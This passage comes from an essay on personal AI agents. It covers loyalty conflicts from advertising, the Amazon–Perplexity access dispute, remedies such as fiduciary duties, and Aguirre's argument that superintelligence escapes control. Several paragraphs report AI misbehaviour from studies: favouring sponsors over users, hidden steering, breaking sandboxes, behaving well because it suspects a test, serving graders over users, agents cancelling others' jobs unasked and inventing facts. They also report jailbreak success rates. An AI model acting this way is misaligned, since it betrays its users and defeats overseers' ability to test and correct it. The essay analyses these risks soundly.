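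Advertising adds another principal, the advertiser, with interests of its own. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on the free and cheapest paid plans in the United States. It labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answers and says that advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT recommends. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Both practices give a company a reason to care what its users buy, though neither proves that the advice gets worse. The more expensive ChatGPT plans have no adverts, but people who cannot afford a lawyer are more likely to be on the free plan.

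Models will favour a sponsor if their instructions encourage it. Addison Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what leading models did when a company's interests conflicted with the user's. Most of the models put the company first in at least some situations. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show what a company could do with these models, but not whether any company does it.

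Users would probably not notice. In an experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that gave ordinary answers, answers with labelled adverts, or answers with hidden ones. They had trouble spotting the hidden adverts and rated the answers containing them more highly, but found the practice manipulative once they knew about it. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2026) had about 2,000 people choose a book using either a search engine or an AI that was secretly promoting certain titles. Of those using the AI, 61% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those using the search engine, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. People may be more careful when choosing a mortgage than a free book, but most also know less about mortgages.

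### Acting on someone else's website

Even a loyal agent is of little use if other organisations refuse to deal with it. The leading American case concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of intruding covertly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), and Amazon sued the following month under federal and Californian computer fraud laws.

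In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. An appeals court paused the order a week later and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it is the user who accesses them (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people who use AI agents to criminal charges. On 10 September, the court rejected another request from Amazon and left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block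 Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling helps users but is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one acting, then she is breaking those terms. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. It would be simpler for Amazon to close their accounts.

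Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

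Amazon has a reasonable case. It argues that agents should work openly and respect a business's refusal, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also objects that Muse appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. But TechYes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block* quotes a Perplexity spokesman who compared Amazon to a shop that lets customers hire a personal shopper only if he works for the shop. Amazon sells its own AI assistant and earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the best product bypasses adverts. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) sees a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

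It seems fair to ask agents to identify themselves, but a dominant shop could then block every agent except its own. A law could require agents to identify themselves and large platforms to admit them. Banking offers a precedent. Since 2018 Britain and the EU have required banks to let licensed firms see a customer's account or make payments from it, if the customer agrees. About 15 million people and businesses in Britain were using such services by mid-2025. Setting this up took years of work on licensing, security standards and rules about who pays when something goes wrong.

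### What might keep an AI loyal

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and the law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold people's data. Experience with financial advice suggests that such a duty could work. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule requiring brokers to put clients' interests first when advising on retirement savings. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of high-fee variable annuities, a type of investment that often pays brokers generous commissions, fell by 52% afterwards.

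A duty of this kind should also be easier to police for an AI than for a broker, who gives advice in private. A regulator could ask a chatbot the same question ten thousand times, changing only which product has a sponsor. But the company might train its model to recognise the test, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise emissions tests. Companies that fear lawsuits may also refuse to give medical or legal advice, which is what people without a doctor or lawyer most need. And the protection can disappear, as the brokers' rule did when a court struck it down in 2018. The lawyers Lina Khan and David Pozen raise the deeper objection that directors who owe a duty to shareholders cannot also be loyal to users when the business makes its money at those users' expense.

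Data portability would make it easier to leave a disloyal provider. European law already lets people transfer the data they have given a company, but not the conclusions the company has drawn from it. Those conclusions are a large part of what an agent learns over several years. Including them in the transferred file would make it more useful to the next agent, but also to a thief or an abusive partner who obtained it.

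Running an open-weight model at home solves the problem of access and much of the problem of loyalty, since nobody can withdraw the model, read the conversations or insert adverts. But the larger models need far more memory than the 16 gigabytes in an ordinary laptop. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports on one whose parameters would take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. The user can instead run a much smaller model, or rent a computer from one of many hosting companies, which still leaves her free to choose the model and to move it.

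A downloaded model also keeps the behaviour its maker trained into it. People who ran the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model on their own machines in 2025 found that it avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the weights were public, so Perplexity retrained the model to answer them and published the result. Critics of open weights worry more that people could also use retraining to remove a model's safeguards.

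Competition is the easiest remedy, and it works on faults that people can see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after users mocked it, and in February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep adverts out of Claude and publicised the promise in a Super Bowl advert. But the people in Cheng's experiments preferred the flattering AI, and most of those in Salvi's did not notice that the AI was steering them. A company competing for such users has little reason to fix either problem, so independent tests that users hear about are also needed.

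### Why Aguirre thinks AI would absorb power

All these remedies assume that somebody could make the AI loyal if they wanted to. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, denies this for superintelligent agents. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he argues that they would absorb power from the people who built them instead of granting it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

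1. People control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.
2. Controlling a superintelligence would be a contest against something faster, more strategic and more capable than we are, and we would lose it.
3. Even if its goals matched ours, it would think too fast and too deeply for our control to mean anything.
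4. Competition and commercial pressure lead developers to neglect control and users to delegate more and more, and the systems may also spread by themselves.
5. AI that is slightly better than people could quickly improve itself, so we are much closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it.

He concludes that the race to build it is self-defeating, because the winner would not possess it for long.

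To illustrate the third premise, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company has 400 hours to work, or ten 40-hour weeks. According to the newsletter Import AI, her staff would mean well but could not wait weeks for every answer, so they would find ways to make decisions without her. She would lose her power without anyone rebelling, even though she would still have her title.

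### Whether a capable AI can stay faithful

The first premise requires more control than people have over most things they use safely. An airline passenger does not understand the aircraft and cannot overrule the pilot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that nobody has absolute control, and counts someone as in control if they can set goals and achieve them. On this view, a user needs to understand what her agent has achieved, not every step it took. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people have enough information to see a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the system. It adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to manage without it. The same could happen to a person whose agent has handled all her money and letters for ten years.

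Aguirre supports the second premise with experiments in which AI systems deceived people, sought power or resisted shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 such studies and concluded that loss of control was only "weakly plausible". The rating is low because the evidence is limited, mostly by the artificial tests, and does not mean the danger is small. Three of the paper's six authors are affiliated with Aguirre's institute, so they had no obvious reason to play the evidence down. But the studies covered models only up to mid-2025.

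Newer results are mixed, but one kind of misbehaviour has fallen sharply. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Developers can therefore greatly reduce this kind of misbehaviour while making a model more capable, which is the best evidence against the idea that control must fail as ability grows.

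But Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it suspected a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release version considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one evaluation. Even 3% would be far too high for an agent with someone's bank details, although ordinary errands seldom give an agent such incentives to misbehave.

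How a model learns to behave also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This suggests that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. However, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

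The most worrying result for a personal AI comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. So training can produce a model that serves whatever grades it instead of its user or the company that built it.

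The example of the slow chief executive is not fully persuasive, because a speed gap alone does not rule out control. Some boards control their companies even though a director who attends five days of meetings a year is there for only about one-fiftieth of the working days. These boards rely on auditors, lawyers and journalists who work at normal speed. A person with a superintelligent agent would likewise need fast helpers to watch it, and these would have to be AI systems that she could trust. Her control would therefore depend on solving alignment for at least some systems.

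Those systems would need to be corrigible. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains this as cooperating with correction, including shutdown and changes to their goals, despite having incentives to resist. A corrigible staff would wait for the chief executive to decide important matters, even when waiting was inefficient. Nobody yet knows whether developers can build corrigibility into a system clever enough to resist correction.

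Another answer is to avoid building the single, all-purpose agent that Aguirre fears. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI could consist of many services with limited tasks rather than one mind pursuing its own goals. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a similar approach called Tool AI, which would allow systems that are highly autonomous, general or intelligent, but not all three at once. Where such a system acts by itself, Aguirre wants its makers to state the probability of failure and justify the figure, if possible with a mathematical proof that people can shut the system down.

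Companies have already exceeded this limit. By Aguirre's definitions, the agents that rewrote Bun in 11 days were probably strong in all three respects. They did what Sumner asked, so the combination did not lead to immediate loss of control. But companies built such agents because customers will pay for ones that need little supervision, which supports Aguirre's fourth premise. That premise is the hardest to answer, because a method of control is useless if developers don't use it.

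The fifth premise depends on how much AI research has to wait for the outside world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that major breakthroughs will still take months to years because testing ideas takes time. It also argues that an AI needs control over important systems to do great harm, and that it can gain that control only through chokepoints where people can stop it, such as physical keys or a rule that several people must approve. The argument is stronger for power stations and laboratories than for software, and the paper accepts that its safeguards may fail in fully digital systems, such as instant financial transfers.

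A personal AI works mostly in such places. It logs in, sends messages and spends money, often before its user could notice. She can restore some of the delay by giving the agent its own account with $200 in it, or by having her bank hold any larger payment for a day. These limits work even if the agent is disloyal, as long as the bank enforces them rather than the agent.

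## What happens if everyone has the capacity of a large organisation?

A spending limit at the bank protects a person from her own AI agent, but not from other people's agents. Even if every agent were perfectly loyal to its user, a few users would want to do terrible things with theirs, and many more would want reasonable things that they cannot all have.

### A vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He worried about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and enormous factories, but physicists could not have known that in advance. Bostrom argued that if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home, no government could have kept its cities safe by ordinary policing.

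His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

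- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States cannot reliably co-operate to solve global problems.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would choose destruction even at great cost to themselves.

The third part matters because small risks add up across many people. If one person in ten million would attempt mass harm, and a billion people have the means, about 100 will try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To reduce that 63% to 1%, defences would have to stop all but about one attempt in 10,000.

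The rate of one in ten million is a guess, and it may be too low. Airline pilots have the means to kill hundreds of people, and since 1990 investigators have blamed at least three airliner crashes on a pilot crashing deliberately. Even if two million people worked as airline pilots in that time, the rate is about one in 700,000, despite airlines screening their pilots. But a suicidal pilot does not necessarily want to devastate civilisation, and someone who does may lack the patience to carry out a plan.

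Until now, anyone who wanted to kill on a vast scale has needed an organisation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had this aim and thousands of members, including trained scientists. Its attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Recruits can be incompetent, lose their nerve or go to the police, which helps protect the public from such plots and also makes coups difficult. An AI that supplied the expertise would remove much of this protection.

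In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen writes that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to do both good and harm. He asks whether people will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", meaning simple instructions, cheap to follow, that a small group with ordinary education and resources could use to cause a catastrophe. He knows of none today, but he thinks people will probably find some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner.

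Nielsen does not think loyalty solves this. A fully obedient AI could do enormous damage if it worked for a doomsday cult, so he thinks how much power AI gives people is a more basic question than whether they control it. If he is right, the remedies for a disloyal AI could make misuse worse, because an adviser that always puts its user's interests first will not refuse to help a murderer.

He does not argue in detail that recipes for ruin exist, and he gives reasons why such an argument is hard to make. Any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find, and anyone who knows of one is wise not to publish it. These are good reasons, but they also make the claim that such recipes exist very hard to test. The claim has some historical support. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry and knew weapons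 well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### What current models offer an attacker

The evidence is strongest for hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on tests with a simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the AI to find. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to hold for much longer than it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which many individuals could afford. No model had completed an attack on even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

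*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Some standard protections were off, the software lacked the latest security updates, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and unlike most real ones. But the models worked alone, and AISI thinks a person guiding them might get better results.

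Attacks outside the laboratory have been less sophisticated. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is a serious problem for organisations with basic security gaps, such as a hospital that has left an old account open, but it is very far from Bostrom's threshold.

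Biology could come closer to that threshold, but the experimental evidence there is more reassuring, though older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. All of them had internet access, and about half could also use leading AI models without some of their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

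So few people finished that the trial could not have ruled out a large effect. The plausible range ran from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though no effect was still plausible. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent biologists. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still cannot do the physical lab work.

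### Better defences or fewer users

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for defence in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, early warning of epidemics and provably secure software. He also thinks such technologies support freedom. He argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have found it easier to govern themselves without a powerful ruler.

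Nielsen's account gives this some support, because whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what people have already built. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. But he concedes that some recipes could be so hard to defend against that the only protection is not to discover them.

Defence has the great advantage that it works without anyone knowing who the 100 attackers are. An air filter, for example, protects people whoever the attacker is, and it also works against flu. Suppose that a government instead monitors a billion people's conversations with their AI, and its software catches 99% of would-be attackers while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag 99 attackers and about a million innocent people, so investigators will have to look into about 10,000 people for each attacker they find.

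Attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who points out that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because it either gets in or does not. A defender gets no such signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. Few people want to pay for their neighbours' defence either, so a state will usually have to fund measures such as filters in every school.

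The main alternative is to restrict who can use the strongest models. Bostrom describes a much more drastic version, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers check whatever the software flags as suspicious. He thinks a vulnerable world might need something like this, but he does not recommend it outright and accepts that it could help a tyrant.

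Milder restrictions already exist, and it is usually a company that applies them. OpenAI refuses more kinds of hacking help to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests from people trying to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, though OpenAI also monitors risky accounts and might notice.

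Restrictions on closed models also become less effective as open-weight models catch up. AISI found that in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, and that the gap later narrowed. It could not say whether open-weight models would match the most recent advances as quickly. Governments could restrict open-weight models too, but people would then lose the option of using AI that nobody can withdraw from them.

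Every restriction gives somebody, usually a company or a government, the power to decide who gets an exception. So it gives corporations and states back some of the capacity that Hillis hoped to spread.

How much restrictions on AI harm individuals depends on what they cover. A patient disputing a bill with her insurer does not need to break into its computers, so a narrow limit on hacking and dangerous biology hardly affects her. It is a bigger obstacle for an independent researcher who wants to check whether the insurer's website leaks medical records. Withholding the best models altogether would be far worse for individuals, and so would reading everyone's conversations, because a state that can find would-be attackers this way can also find its critics.

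Buterin saw this problem and in 2025 suggested a fallback in case better defences and legal liability were not enough. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies renew the permission to run every week. The permission would cover them all or none, so no government could keep its own machines running while switching off its rivals'. This avoids favouring one user over another, but every powerful state would have to agree to it, including for its army's computers.

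For now, the better policy seems to be restricting a few dangerous abilities for a limited time and letting defenders use them first. Even a six-month delay is useful if hospitals and software companies spend it fixing their systems. Otherwise, attackers will be able to do the same things six months later.

### Loyal agents and shared resources

Most people don't want to harm anyone, but their agents can still get in each other's way. If a clinic has 100 free appointments and 100 patients who need one each, a loyal agent might book two for its user and cancel the less convenient one later. If every agent does this, the first 50 patients take all the appointments, and the other 50 have to wait for cancellations. Making the agents more loyal would not help, because each has already served its user well.

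*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how AI agents handle such conflicts in 77 scenarios across four settings. In each run, either a single agent served every user, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, except the last row, which covers four models.

| Setting | What counted as success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
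|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who share an overnight AI budget | Value of the work finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers who share the machines that test code before a release | Value of the changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients who call a fully booked clinic | The patient gets an appointment in time, and whoever loses theirs gets a new one | 84.3% | 70.5% |
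| Groups that share a food order or a trip | The group's order or booking respects one member's special request | About twice as often | About half as often |

Agents that could not communicate managed only 7% in the first setting. The gaps also varied between models. When patients at the clinic gave all the relevant facts in a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well with separate agents (92.8%) as with one agent (96.8%).

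In the budget setting, many agents did nothing, and greed was not the main reason the agents failed. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. With some models, agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, although the users whose jobs were cancelled might not have considered the results better.

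In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But by the time that agent paid, the request had reached its working memory in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Agents also invented facts about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models.

Agents that think alike can also crowd the same resource, as when everyone's AI recommends the same road and it fills up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents, all running on the same model, that had to choose where to send their requests. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. When the researchers gave each agent a different number to help them make different choices, the average rose to 7.25. When they gave every agent the same number, it fell to about 5. One of the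 other models, Haiku, made the same choice whatever the researchers did.

The faults *Worse Together* found were often easy to fix. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus agents' success to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. In the budget setting, groups of every size did better with a lead agent directing them. So people do not have to give up their own agents to share things well, but somebody has to write the instructions or appoint the lead. In these tests, that was a researcher with no stake in the result. In practice, it might be a company that has one, such as Amazon.

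### Whether people would rebuild organisations

A group of people with a leader, rules and a shared budget is already an organisation, or close to one. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels published a study of Europe's socialist parties, especially Germany's, whose members were more sincerely committed to equality than those of most organisations. He concluded that a few leaders end up in control of any large organisation. Ordinary members lack the time and expertise to run it, so they rely on officials, who then control the information and meetings and become very hard to remove.

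Cheap technology has not ended this pattern. In 2014, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested Michels's idea on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. As the wikis grew, they appointed new administrators less often, and existing administrators used their powers more against other contributors. Founders tended to stay in charge, even though almost anyone can start a wiki.

Personal AI could weaken one of Michels's causes by reading the organisation's accounts and minutes on each member's behalf and explaining what the leaders were doing. The members would still have to act. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members can put pressure on an organisation by leaving or by complaining. AI should make both easier. For example, it could find someone a better insurer and fill in the forms, or write a complaint and collect signatures.

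Leaving works best when people can take what they value with them. In 2010 many of the volunteers who developed the free office software OpenOffice no longer trusted its new owner, Oracle. They copied the code, which its licence allowed, and started LibreOffice. Oracle gave up its commercial version of OpenOffice the next year. A Facebook user can copy her photographs to another site, but she can't move her friends there. Agents could help them all move together by promising each other that their users will switch if the others do. This would be little use to someone who wants to leave a state and has nowhere to go.

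Hirschman also noticed a danger in easy exit. The members who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses the complaints that might have improved things for everybody else. If people with the best AI leave a bad insurer, it may treat its remaining customers worse.

Some groups could avoid becoming entrenched by disbanding once their work is done. Ten thousand patients might join forces against an insurer over one clause and disband when they win, before any officials become entrenched. This suits a single dispute, but people also want organisations that last, because insurance is worthless if the insurer has disbanded by the time they fall ill. If those patients founded their own insurer, it would need a reserve fund, managers and rules for refusing claims. It would also have to compete with other insurers, so the same selection that shaped the old company would act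 on the new one. The patients would still have gained something if the next group could leave more easily than they did, which would require members to have the right to take their records and their share of the reserves with them.
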